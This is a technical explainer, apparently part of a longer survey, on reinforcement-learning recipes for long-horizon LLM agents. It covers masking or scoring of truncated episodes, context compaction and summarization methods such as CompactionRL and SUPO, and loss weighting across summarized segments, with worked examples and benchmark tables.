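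That result seems to contradict the Nebius warning, but it measures loops as a share of truncated responses, not of all responses. If 60 of 100 truncated responses are loops, and the filter makes responses longer so that another 50 without loops are truncated, the share falls from 60% to 40% even though the number of loops is the same. Measuring loops as a share of all episodes would settle the question for an agent.

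A trainer that checks for repetition could also give looping episodes a score of 0 and keep them in the loss, while masking the other truncated episodes. Li and colleagues made a similar exception for repeated text in their partial masking, but they didn't test the exception separately. For a coding agent, the check would need to cover the files as well as the commands, because rerunning a test after an edit isn't a loop.

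Liu and colleagues left the filter out of Lite PPO, the simple method they recommend for base models, because, they say, filtering restricts small models' ability to write long, complex responses. In their own test at 20k, however, the filtered model wrote longer responses. Lite PPO beat DAPO in their comparison, but the two methods also differ in several other ways.

### Training and deployment

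kalomaze objects to masking in principle. The post reports no experiment of its own, so it's an argument about how the method works. In deployment, nobody removes the episodes that run too long before judging the agent. A trainer who masks them is improving the agent on a selected part of its behavior, while users get all of it. Masking doesn't push the agent away from what it hides: "It is the absence of pressure."

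kalomaze also expects masking to hurt most on hard problems, because those usually need longer reasoning and so lose more of their episodes. As a possible example, the post points to Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reasoning project, where rewards rose while evaluation results got worse, but it concedes that there were too many other differences to blame the mask.

The claim about pressure is correct if the trainer removes truncated episodes before computing the baseline, which allows the stalling described earlier. It is less accurate if the baseline counts them as 0, because this indirectly encourages finishing to some extent. kalomaze regards counting masked episodes in the baseline as a second source of bias, but the calculation suggests that, if a trainer does mask, counting them is better than removing them.

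One reply is that a score of 0 can be a false label. This argument is stronger when more of the truncated episodes were close to success. In SWE-Master, almost a quarter of truncated episodes had already succeeded. But when Together AI evaluated DeepSWE with different context lengths, extending the context beyond 32K tokens added no more than about two points. Few of the episodes that ran past 32K would have succeeded with more room, so a score of 0 would usually have been right. A score of 0 can also be wrong if users allow more turns than the trainer does, because the agent might have succeeded with the extra turns.

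Another reply is to combine the mask with a length penalty, so that the agent learns to finish early and the mask rarely applies. kalomaze considers this the best case for masking, but points out that the penalty may be too weak and that many public DAPO implementations omit it.

The combination can also backfire, depending on the baseline. Suppose that, with DAPO's rewards and its soft overlong penalty, five of eight responses are correct and short, and each scores +1. Another is correct but finishes at 20,000 tokens, close to the limit of 20,480, so the penalty reduces its score to 0.12. The last two run over the limit and score −2. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

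| Treatment | Correct but late | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.02 | −2.14 |
| Masked after the baseline | −0.02 | none |
| Masked before the baseline | −0.74 | none |

If the trainer masks truncated responses before computing the baseline, the update discourages correct answers that arrive late but not responses that are cut off before answering. A trainer who uses both the mask and the penalty should therefore include the truncated responses, with their penalties, in the baseline, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does with a fixed negative reward. This keeps late answers from being rated much lower than they should be, but it still discourages overrunning only indirectly.

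If an agent keeps running over its limit, kalomaze would rather score the truncated episodes as failures, use the length penalty alone, or first fine-tune the model on its shorter successful episodes. All three options keep the truncated episodes in the reinforcement learning update.

### Which recipes filter in 2026

Agent developers haven't settled on one approach. The table lists recipes published in 2026, plus NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, whose coding stages both use overlong filtering.

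| Recipe | Type of agent | Treatment of truncated episodes |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super | Coding | Masked at the length cap |
| Geng and colleagues | Scientific code repair | Masked after the baseline |
| *SynPlanResearch-R1* | Web research | Masked after a negative reward enters the baseline |
| *SWE-Master* | Coding | Kept, at half the test result |
| Arctic-SWE | Coding | Kept, normally with a score of 0 |
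| Maco-RL | Coding, terminal and office work | Kept, at 0.8 × the test result or 0 |
| KLong | Reproducing research papers | Kept, with partial credit |
| RUBAS | Safe tool use | Kept, with a score of −0.5 |

NVIDIA's first coding stage trains on single steps, so its filter applies to one long response. The second stage runs whole episodes, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the filter also covers the turn limit and the timeout. If it covers only the length cap, episodes that run out of turns or time stay in the loss. The documentation also doesn't specify whether masked episodes count in the baseline.

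Large groups make masking less wasteful. NVIDIA runs 32 episodes per task in the second stage, so even with 20% truncation about 26 would remain on average. SWE-Master runs only four, so at the same truncation rate about 18% of its groups would have at most two episodes left in the loss.

Some developers filter episodes by length and outcome rather than by whether they hit a limit. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which trains small models for long exploration tasks, describes a principle of "filtering over attribution", meaning that it's better to remove a confusing episode than to work out which step went wrong. One of its filters removes very long failures, because the source of the error is hard to find, and very short successes, because the model has little left to learn from them.

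Removing only the failures among long episodes strongly biases the agent toward continuing. Suppose the baseline is 0.4 and an agent that keeps going has a 20% chance of success. If every long episode stays in the loss, continuing has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the trainer drops the failures after computing the baseline, only the successes contribute, and the expected advantage becomes 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.12, so the update encourages the agent to continue. Removing very short successes as well strengthens this bias, because quick solutions are no longer rewarded.

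*ClawGym II* (2026) trains agents inside existing agent software and records each episode's calls to the model as a tree. It also filters by something other than length, discarding an episode if its tree has too many branches, which usually means that generation has failed or is repeating itself. The Nebius objection applies even more directly to this filter than to a length limit, because the discarded episodes are the ones most likely to show the agent what to avoid.

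## Summarizing the history so that an episode can continue

Scoring and masking apply after an episode has stopped. Compaction, the third option from the first section, replaces the earlier history with a summary before the context window fills, so the episode can continue.

Coding tools such as OpenHands and Cursor already summarize long histories in everyday use. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) made summarization part of training, so that the model learns both to write summaries and to work from them. The developers of GLM-5.2 use the method in their training pipeline.

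### One compaction, step by step

The software compares the length of the history, $|h_t|$, with the context budget $C$, and starts a compaction when

$$C - |h_t| < 10{,}240$$

It then goes through these steps:

1. It adds a fixed request for a summary, which repeats the original task.
2. The model writes the summary under nine headings, including the files it has examined or changed, the errors it met, its decisions and the work still to do. The request asks for exact commands and error messages where they matter.
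3. The software builds a new context from the system prompt, a short text containing the summary, and the last two turns word for word. If two turns don't fit, it keeps fewer.
4. The agent continues from there. It can go through this at most three times per episode.

The formula for the new context leaves out the original issue, so the agent sees the requirements only if the summary records them. However, the instructions for grading summaries list the original prompt as part of the resumed context, so the software may have included it anyway. Copying the issue into the new context takes few tokens and keeps the requirements available even if the summary omits them.

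Compaction can also come too late. An agent with 11,000 tokens left is still above the threshold, so a test log of 13,000 tokens would overflow the window before the model could summarize the history. To prevent this, the threshold has to leave room for one more response, one more tool output, and the summary with its request. That comes to about 17,300 tokens if responses can reach 10,240 tokens, tool outputs are capped at 4,096, and the summary and its request take about 3,000.

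The training algorithm comes from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). It runs one episode per task and uses a critic as the baseline. Group methods must wait for the slowest episode in each group, and compaction makes that wait longer because some episodes go through several windows while others finish in one.

### A token budget for an 80k window

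The agent in the first section printed a large file, ran the full test suite and overflowed a 64k window on turn 43. This example gives the same agent an 80,000-token window and compaction. We assume 650 tokens per ordinary turn, 3,000 for the summary and its request, and 5,800 to start each new context (2,500 for the system prompt and resume text, 2,000 for the summary and 1,300 for the last two turns).

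| Event | Tokens added | Context afterwards | Turn reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the test log | 58,500 | 58,500 | 32 |
| 18 ordinary turns | 11,700 | 70,200 | 50 |
| Summary request and summary | 3,000 | 73,200 | 50 |
| First new context | – | 5,800 | 50 |
| 99 ordinary turns | 64,350 | 70,150 | 149 |
| Second new context | – | 5,800 | 149 |
| 99 ordinary turns | 64,350 | 70,150 | 248 |
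| Third new context | – | 5,800 | 248 |
| 114 ordinary turns | 74,100 | 79,900 | 362 |

This episode would overflow on turn 66 without compaction, but compaction gives the agent room for 362 turns. CompactionRL's evaluations stop at 250 turns, so the agent would reach that limit just after its third compaction. Compaction makes truncation rarer, but the trainer still has to decide how to score episodes that reach a limit.

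Li, Hou and colleagues describe this setting as an effective budget of up to 320,000 tokens (4 × 80,000). In the example, about 273,000 tokens of work fit, because each window must also hold the prompt and leave room for a summary.

Compaction leaves room for fewer turns when the new context is larger. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) uses the same method with a 128,000-token budget, and its new context fills about 45% of the window. At that share, an 80,000-token window would start again at 36,000 tokens, and the next compaction would come after 52 ordinary turns instead of 99.

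### How much the summary matters

Li, Hou and colleagues first tested whether the quality of the summary affects the outcome. They had GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, do all the coding work, and changed only the model that wrote the summaries:

| Summarizer | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Summaries per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.010 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash itself | 50.5% | 1.075 |
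| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.126 |

The best and worst summarizers are 6.5 points apart, although the agent read only about one summary per episode on average. The summary also proposes next steps, so part of this gap may come from a stronger model passing on ideas for the fix that the coding model hadn't had, rather than from better memory.

The summaries that Li, Hou and colleagues rated poorly often misreported the state of the work. Some recorded that tests had failed but gave the wrong cause. Others presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or marked the task as done because the tests passed, even though the code still broke an explicit requirement. In one episode, the summary gave an old database failure as the current test status, although a later run had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

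### Results with and without compaction in training

The main experiment covers GLM-4.7-Flash with a 64k window and GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with an 80k window. The training tasks come from SWE-Dev, a set of software engineering problems. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has the agent solve tasks on a command line. Scores are percentages, with the standard deviation over three evaluation runs:

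| Training | Compaction in evaluation | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | No | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 2.8 |
| Before RL | Yes | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 0.9 | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary RL | No | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 20.2 ± 3.7 |
| Ordinary RL | Yes | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
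| RL with compaction, summaries masked | Yes | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.0 | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 20.2 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

CompactionRL has the highest score in every column. The paper's headline gains on SWE-bench Verified, 5.5 points for Flash and 6.6 for Air, are relative to the model before reinforcement learning. Against the better of the two ordinary RL results, the gains are 3.5 and 3.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 3.3 and 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench.

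The SWE-bench scores come from a random sample of 200 of the 500 tasks, so 3.5 points is seven tasks. The standard deviations cover repeated evaluations of the same trained model, not repeated training. Li, Hou and colleagues also trained with two random seeds and found similar performance, but give no figures. The improvement is probably real, since it appears in both models and on both benchmarks, but its size is uncertain.

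Turning on compaction after ordinary RL had opposite effects on the two models. Flash's score fell from 52.5% to 48.2%, below its score with compaction before any RL. Air's score rose from 58.3% to 62.5%. A developer who trains without compaction but plans to add it at deployment therefore needs to test the combination first.

The trained Air model also depends on compaction. Without compaction, it scored 59.1%, about the same as after ordinary RL. Allowing one compaction raised the score to 65.3% and allowing three raised it to 66.4%, so most of the benefit came from the first. Keeping the last two turns word for word made little difference, as the model scored 66.0% without them. Even with a 32k window, it solved 63.0% of the tasks.

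### Comparison with a longer window

The obvious alternative to compaction is a larger window. Li, Hou and colleagues trained Air with ordinary RL in a 160k window and evaluated both models in both settings:

| Training | SWE-bench, 80k with compaction | SWE-bench, 160k window | Terminal-Bench, 80k with compaction | Terminal-Bench, 160k window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 2.1 |
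| Ordinary RL at 160k | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 23.2 ± 2.8 | 22.1 ± 1.4 |
| CompactionRL at 80k | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |

On SWE-bench, each trained model did best in the setting it had trained in. In those settings, CompactionRL is ahead by 2.4 points, or about five tasks. But it also had more total room, with up to four 80k windows against a single 160k window. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a summary is better than the full history, only that a trainer who can't train with a 160k window can do at least as well with compaction.

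### How the ordinary run scored overflow

The ordinary RL run needed a rule for episodes that filled the context window. Li, Hou and colleagues say only that execution ends when the budget runs out and that the reward depends on whether the task was completed correctly. An episode that overflowed may have scored 0 automatically, or it may have been scored by testing the files the agent left behind. The run used a critic, so the trainer could also have bootstrapped from the critic's value estimate at the cutoff, but the paper doesn't mention this.

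The ordinary run is the baseline for the comparison, and a different treatment of truncated episodes might have made it stronger or weaker, as happened in *SWE-Master*. CompactionRL's lead over that baseline therefore doesn't measure compaction against the best way of handling overflow.

### What compaction does to length

Li, Hou and colleagues tracked how much Air wrote during training:

| Training | Reasoning tokens per turn | Summary length |
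|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Fell | No summaries |
| RL with compaction, summaries masked | Fell | Fell |
| CompactionRL | Rose | Rose |

They suggest that compaction leaves the agent more usable context for reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the run with masked summaries had the same room and its reasoning became shorter. Training the summaries must also have contributed, perhaps because the same weights produce both the summaries and the reasoning, and rewarding detailed summaries makes the model write more elsewhere too.

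Reasoning also got shorter in the masked run, where the agent could use up to four windows and had much less reason to save tokens. This makes it less clear that pressure to finish explains the shorter reasoning in ordinary RL, even if overflows scored 0 there.

Despite its longer reasoning, the CompactionRL agent made fewer tool calls and needed fewer compactions in evaluation than the model before RL, although it needed more compactions than the model trained with ordinary RL. Li, Hou and colleagues attribute the reductions to better summaries, which spare the agent from exploring the same files again.

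In a direct test of the summaries, Claude Opus 5 rated them from 0 to 5. The ratings cover 79 of the 200 tasks, on which CompactionRL, ordinary RL or both triggered a compaction. CompactionRL's summaries averaged 3.52 and those of ordinary RL 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.42. The share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2% with ordinary RL to 11.9% with CompactionRL. The largest improvement was in recording the task's requirements.

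On the tasks where both models compacted, the model trained with CompactionRL solved 38.10% and the one trained with ordinary RL solved 28.57%. These percentages equal 8/21 and 6/21, so the comparison may cover as few as 21 tasks, in which case the first model solved only two more than the second.

### Untrained summaries and longer trajectories

Lindenbauer and colleagues studied summaries without reinforcement learning. They gave a coding agent up to 250 turns on SWE-bench Verified and compared three ways of handling its history. The first kept everything. The second kept all the agent's reasoning and commands but replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a short note that some lines were missing. They call this observation masking, which is unrelated to the loss mask. The third had a model summarize 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten in full.

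| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task. Both methods roughly halved the cost, and summaries were no better overall than hiding old outputs. For Gemini with thinking, summaries were worse, and the share of tasks solved was nine percentage points lower than with the full history.

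Summaries also made the agents work longer. Qwen3-Coder's average trajectory was 13% longer with summaries than with old outputs hidden. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns instead of 44, which the paper reports as a 15% increase, although the rounded averages imply 18%. Qwen3-32B was an exception, because hiding old outputs made its trajectories 13% longer than with the full history.

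Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. In training, an agent that keeps going would reach the turn limit more often, so a trainer who adds compaction should watch for turn-limit truncations as context overflows disappear. Training may reduce the effect, since the agent trained with CompactionRL made fewer tool calls than the untrained model when both used compaction.

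CompactionRL doesn't compare its method with hiding old tool outputs, which would have been a useful baseline. If tool outputs make up 70% of a 650-token turn and the note replacing them takes ten tokens, each old turn shrinks to about 205 tokens. An 80k window then holds about 350 turns, nearly as many as three compactions allowed in the budget above. An agent that reasons at length would benefit much less, because its own text stays in the history. Hiding outputs only slows the growth of the history, so a long enough episode still overflows.

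The two methods can be combined. Lindenbauer and colleagues hid old outputs from the start and summarized only after 43 turns had built up. In a test on 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than hiding outputs alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

### Collapsing old screenshots

Hiding old outputs complicates training because the context changes on every turn. The trainer should compute each action's probability from the context the agent saw when it acted, so a 50-turn episode could require 50 separate training sequences. The problem is greatest for agents that operate a desktop, since old screenshots take up most of their history.

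*SCALECUA* (2026) reduces the number of sequences by removing screenshots in batches. With a setting of five, the history grows to ten screenshots, then the software saves that stretch as a training sequence and drops the oldest five. A 50-turn episode produces about ten sequences. Keeping between five and eight screenshots best balanced the resources used to run episodes against those used to update the model.

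*CUA-Gym* instead cuts each episode into overlapping slices for training, one every ten turns. In a typical slice, the early turns keep their text but a short placeholder replaces each screenshot, and the later turns appear in full. The loss covers only what the agent wrote in those later turns. Each slice receives the reward of the whole episode.

Under 1% of slices still exceed the 144,000-token cap. The trainer replaces each of these with padding and masks it completely. This is overlong filtering applied to part of an episode, so the agent's other slices from that episode still contribute to the update.

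*CUA-Gym* argues that cutting off long episodes would throw away the late turns, where success or failure is decided. It rejects summaries because they need an extra model call, vary in quality, and lose the link between the pixels of a screenshot and the coordinates of a click. Replacing an old screenshot with a placeholder avoids the extra call and gives the same result every time, but the agent loses any information in the screenshot that it didn't write down. The paper doesn't base its argument on a comparison of these methods.

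Slicing can also create a mismatch between the context in which the agent chose an action and the context from which the trainer computes that action's probability. This happens when a slice has a placeholder for a screenshot that the agent could still see when it acted. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which slices episodes in the same way, also collapses old screenshots when the agent is in use, keeping at most 20 images in view. The schedules for collapsing screenshots still differ, but the model receives the same kind of shortened history in training and in use.

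The *CUA-Gym* agent learned to use fewer turns even though its training had no length penalty. Its average rose from about one tool call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, for example by typing text and pressing a key in the same turn. Its episodes became 33–45% shorter at the same level of success. *CUA-Gym* attributes this to pressure from the step budget, because episodes that finish in time earn more than those that don't.

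The paper's settings may also have an influence, because the trainer starts 20 episodes per task and keeps the first 16 valid ones, which usually excludes the slowest. The trainer also discards episodes that time out. If these include episodes that ran out of steps, the paper's explanation fails, because such episodes never enter the comparison. They probably don't, since the paper uses "timeout" for server faults when it describes failure handling.

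### Branches that return a summary

CompactionRL summarizes when the window is nearly full, which can interrupt the agent in the middle of a step. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose when to summarize. The agent calls a `branch` tool to open a side thread for a subtask, such as finding the function that a bug report mentions. When the subtask is done, it calls `return` to close the side thread and send back a message with the result. The software then removes the intermediate steps, so the main thread contains only the request and the message.

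A branch can't open further branches. The window is 32,768 tokens, and with up to ten branches an episode can use 327,680 in total.

Rewarding only the final result didn't teach the agent to use branches well. It did heavy work in the main thread, or stayed in a branch after finishing the subtask. The trainer therefore adds a penalty $Q$ to particular tokens:

- When the main thread exceeds half the window, $Q$ is −1 for its tokens, except in turns that open a branch.
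- When another model judges that a branch went beyond its subtask, $Q$ is −0.2 for all of that branch.
- When a tool call fails, $Q$ is −1 for that turn.

The advantage of a token is then

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(R + Q,\, 0,\, 1) - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and the clip keeps the sum between 0 and 1. In a group of eight with four successes, this gives:

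| Tokens | Episode succeeded | Episode failed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +1 | −1 |
| Branch beyond its subtask | +0.6 | −1 |
| Overfull main thread or failed call | −1 | −1 |

Because of the clip, the penalties don't affect failed episodes. They only stop a successful episode from reinforcing poor use of the context. If all eight episodes fail, there is no gradient, so the penalties, unlike a score of −1 for truncation, can't favor one kind of failure over another.

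Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on coding and on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions:

| Agent after training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus (150 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32k | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history | 327k | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries when full | 32k, up to ten summaries | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Branches, no penalties | 32k, up to ten branches | 56.7% | 56.4% |
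| Branches with penalties | 32k, up to ten branches | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The fairest comparison with summaries is the branching run without penalties, because both use the same reward. Branching scores 4.0 points higher on research questions and 1.4 points higher on coding. With penalties, the lead grows to 9.3 and 3.0 points. On coding, the final agent solved only three more tasks than the one with a 327k-token window, but it never needed more than 32k tokens at a time.

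The run without penalties shows that an agent can improve while finishing less often. On SWE-bench, training without penalties lowered the share of episodes that finished within the context limit from 78.1% to 61.2% but raised the success rate from 49.2% to 56.4%. With penalties, 96.2% finished. On the research questions, the main thread averaged 7,752 tokens with penalties and 22,285 without them.

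The agent with penalties finished far more SWE-bench tasks than the agent without them, but its success rate was only 1.6 points higher. If every unfinished attempt had failed, the agent without penalties would have solved 92% of the tasks it finished, and the agent with penalties only 60%. This large gap suggests that many unfinished attempts passed the tests anyway, as a quarter of the truncated patches did in *SWE-Master*.

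Training with branches made episodes longer overall. Tool calls per coding task rose from 72.8 before training to 96.5 after, and the agent's output on the hardest research questions grew from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000. The main thread became shorter, so a trainer who tracks only its length would miss this growth.

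## Dividing reward and loss over a summarized episode

Compaction spreads an episode over several context windows, but the tests run only once, at the end. An agent that compacts three times works in four windows and receives a single reward. The trainer has to decide how much each window counts in the update, and whether the first window should get the same credit as the last.

### From one episode to several sequences

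The trainer has to split a compacted episode into separate sequences at each summary, because it must compute each action's probability from the context the agent saw when it took that action.

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) derived the correct gradient in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*. Their method is called SUPO (summarization augmented policy optimization). Writing a summary is one of the agent's actions, so the policy gradient from the first section still applies, and the trainer can group its terms by segment:

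$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{s=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in s} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

$K$ is the number of segments, and $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$, which consists of the task prompt, the latest summary and the turns since then. Each segment starts with the prompt and the previous summary and ends with the next summary or the final answer. It is an ordinary training sequence, so existing training software can process it without changes. The same reward $R$ multiplies every segment.

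The final reward therefore also trains the summaries. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the agent counts pairs of students by comparing their heights, one pair per function call. Before training, its summary included the count so far but not which pairs it had compared, so it couldn't continue correctly in the next segment. After training, the summary included the last pair compared and the next one to compare.

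SUPO handles large tool outputs by dropping the turn that pushes the history over the threshold and summarizing everything before it, so a long test log can't take up the space needed for the summary. The dropped turn isn't in any training sequence, so it gets no gradient. A search agent loses one lookup this way, but a coding agent may have edited a file in that turn, and the summary wouldn't mention the edit.

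The number of training sequences also varies from batch to batch. With 32 tasks, eight episodes per task and up to two summaries per episode, a batch contains between 256 and 768 sequences. SUPO adds fully masked dummy sequences until the number of sequences is a multiple of the size the trainer needs.

### How much each segment counts

The formula above sums the gradients of all the agent's actions. In practice, trainers also divide the loss to keep its size stable, and the choice of divisor can give some episodes extra weight.

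Suppose two agents each write 12,000 tokens. The first gets short tool outputs and finishes in one context window. The second prints several large files and has to compact its context three times, which splits its episode into four segments of 3,000 agent tokens each.

| | One segment | Four segments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss, averaged per segment | 20% | 80% |
| Weight of one token, averaged per segment | 1/60,000 | 1/15,000 |
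| Share of the loss, averaged per token | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of one token, averaged per token | 1/24,000 | 1/24,000 |

If the trainer averages within each segment and then across segments, the second episode counts four times as much as the first, only because its tools printed more text. Averaging over all tokens removes this bias. If the second agent had written 24,000 tokens, its episode would make up two thirds of the loss under token averaging, however often it compacted its context.

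The bias can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the first agent passes the tests, with an advantage of +1, and the second fails, with an advantage of −1. Both spent 500 tokens reproducing the bug. With token averaging, their contributions to the update on this step roughly cancel. With segment averaging, the failure counts four times as much, so the update discourages reproducing the bug.

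Short summaries make the imbalance worse if each summary is its own segment, as in CompactionRL, the method from the previous section. An episode with three compactions then has seven segments, four of work and three of summary. If a summary has 2,000 tokens and a work segment has 10,000, segment averaging gives each summary token five times the weight of a work token.

In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) give a formula for their training method, ReSum-GRPO, that divides by the total number of segments. Unless their code averages differently, an episode with four segments gets four times the weight of an episode with one. (*ReSum* (2026), a paper about summarizing within a model's reasoning, is unrelated.)

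ReSum-GRPO avoids the problem with short summary segments because the summaries come from a separate 30-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning doesn't update. The trainer computes one advantage per episode from the final answer and copies it to every segment. On three web research benchmarks, Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.5% from adding summaries without training, and a further 8.2% from ReSum-GRPO. Training can therefore work with this formula, though they don't compare it with token averaging when they describe their method.

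### SUPO's shared advantage

SUPO divides its loss by the total number of agent tokens in the group, so the number of segments doesn't affect a token's weight. It computes the ordinary group-relative advantage over eight episodes per task and applies each episode's advantage to all of its segments.

A trainer could easily compute the group mean over segments instead, since the segments arrive as separate sequences. The reward of an episode with three segments would then count three times in the mean. Suppose four agents succeed in three segments each and four fail in one segment each:

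| Mean and standard deviation over | Successful episodes | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight episodes | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sixteen segments | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Averaging over segments weakens the signal from long successes, and Lu and colleagues suspect this is why this method performed worse in their tests. But the effect depends on which episodes are long. If the failures had three segments and the successes one, the advantages would be +1.73 for successes and −0.58 for failures, so long failures would get a smaller penalty.

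Lu and colleagues tested SUPO on CodeGym and on BrowseComp-Plus, the research benchmark from the previous section. In CodeGym, the agent solves a programming problem by calling functions one at a time and isn't allowed to write code. Their conference poster adds results for SWE-bench Verified.

| Task and method | Context | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, GRPO | 32K | 32.0% | 44.5% | 52.1 |
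| CodeGym, SUPO | 8 × 4K | 32.8% | 47.7% | 54.7 |
| CodeGym, SUPO with mean over segments | 8 × 4K | 32.8% | 42.1% | 47.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO | 64K | 28.0% | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO | 3 × 64K | 31.0% | 53.0% | 19.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO with mean over segments | 3 × 64K | 31.0% | 49.0% | 17.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GRPO | 32K | 43.6% | 48.0% | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, SUPO | 10 × 32K | 46.8% | 55.0% | 74.9 |

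Only the CodeGym comparison gives both methods the same total context. SUPO leads there by 3.2 points, or four of the 128 test problems, with a window one-eighth the size of the baseline's. Its 14-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus is larger, but there it had three times the baseline's total context, and the test set has only 100 questions.

The two final SWE-bench scores are identical to those of the full-history and summary agents in Sun and colleagues' paper on branching. Six of that paper's seven authors also worked on SUPO, so the scores probably come from the same runs and are not independent confirmation.

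### When the summary budget runs out

An agent that can compact twice can still fill its third window without answering. It can also run out of turns first, since SUPO allows at most 100 steps per episode. In both cases, SUPO masks every segment of the episode. It applies the mask after computing the baseline, so the episode's reward still counts in the group mean, which keeps some pressure on the agent to finish. The masked tokens stay in the denominator, so the update shrinks as more episodes are masked.

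Lu and colleagues give a reason that applies only to compacted episodes. An agent may summarize well and still run out of budget, and a score of 0 would then discourage its good summaries. Suppose eight agents work on a question with at most two summaries each:

| Outcome | Episodes | Summaries written | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first window | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Wrong in the first window | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
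| Correct after two summaries | 1 | 2 | +1.73 |
| Out of budget after two summaries | 4 | 8 | −0.58 |

The advantages of the ten summaries sum to −1.15 without the mask and +3.46 with it. Truncated episodes always contain the most summaries, so without a mask they can easily outweigh the successes.

The agent must summarize when its window fills, but it can avoid this by answering earlier. When Lu and colleagues trained without the mask, more episodes ended within the first window, and the success rate of episodes with a summary fell to 0 during training. The number of tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus also dropped quickly.

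| | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGym accuracy | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| CodeGym tool calls | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus tool calls | 19.2 | 10.7 |

This is evidence for masking, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On BrowseComp-Plus, they stopped the unmasked run after three passes through the data because it was doing badly, while the masked run had five. On CodeGym, the difference is three problems, and the unmasked agent still made 52 tool calls on average. A single 4K window would leave fewer than 80 tokens for each call, so the agent probably still relied on summaries in the final test.

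The collapse need not contradict the earlier calculation, in which a score of 0 makes the expected update follow the overall success rate. An update can improve the success rate now and still lead to a worse agent later. If most long episodes run out of budget early in training, answering in the first window earns more reward at that point. The agent then gets less practice at continuing from a summary, which is the skill it needs for harder questions.

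Masking alone doesn't keep episodes long. Lu and colleagues also used the mask in their GRPO run, and the average number of tool calls still fell.

After training, they allowed the agent up to 23 summaries instead of two, which raised SUPO's highest accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 53% to 60%. Some episodes that ran out of summaries would therefore have succeeded with more, and a score of 0 would have wrongly marked them as failures. But the gain is only seven questions out of the 47 that the agent had failed with two summaries.

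Other methods treat an exhausted budget differently. *ReSum* ends an episode that exceeds its resource budget and marks it as a failure. CompactionRL's loss covers everything the agent wrote and does not mask truncated episodes, so an episode that fills its fourth context window apparently stays in the update with whatever reward it earns.

Splitting an episode makes the mask easier to get wrong:

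- If the software flags only the last segment as truncated, the earlier ones stay in the loss with a negative advantage. The flag has to apply to the whole episode.
- If the trainer identifies truncation by length, it may mask segments that ended in a normal summary, because those are nearly as long as the window.
- SUPO's formula keeps an episode if its turns and summaries don't exceed their limits. An episode that stops exactly at a limit without an answer meets that condition too, so the code should check for a missing answer.

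### CompactionRL's critic and discount

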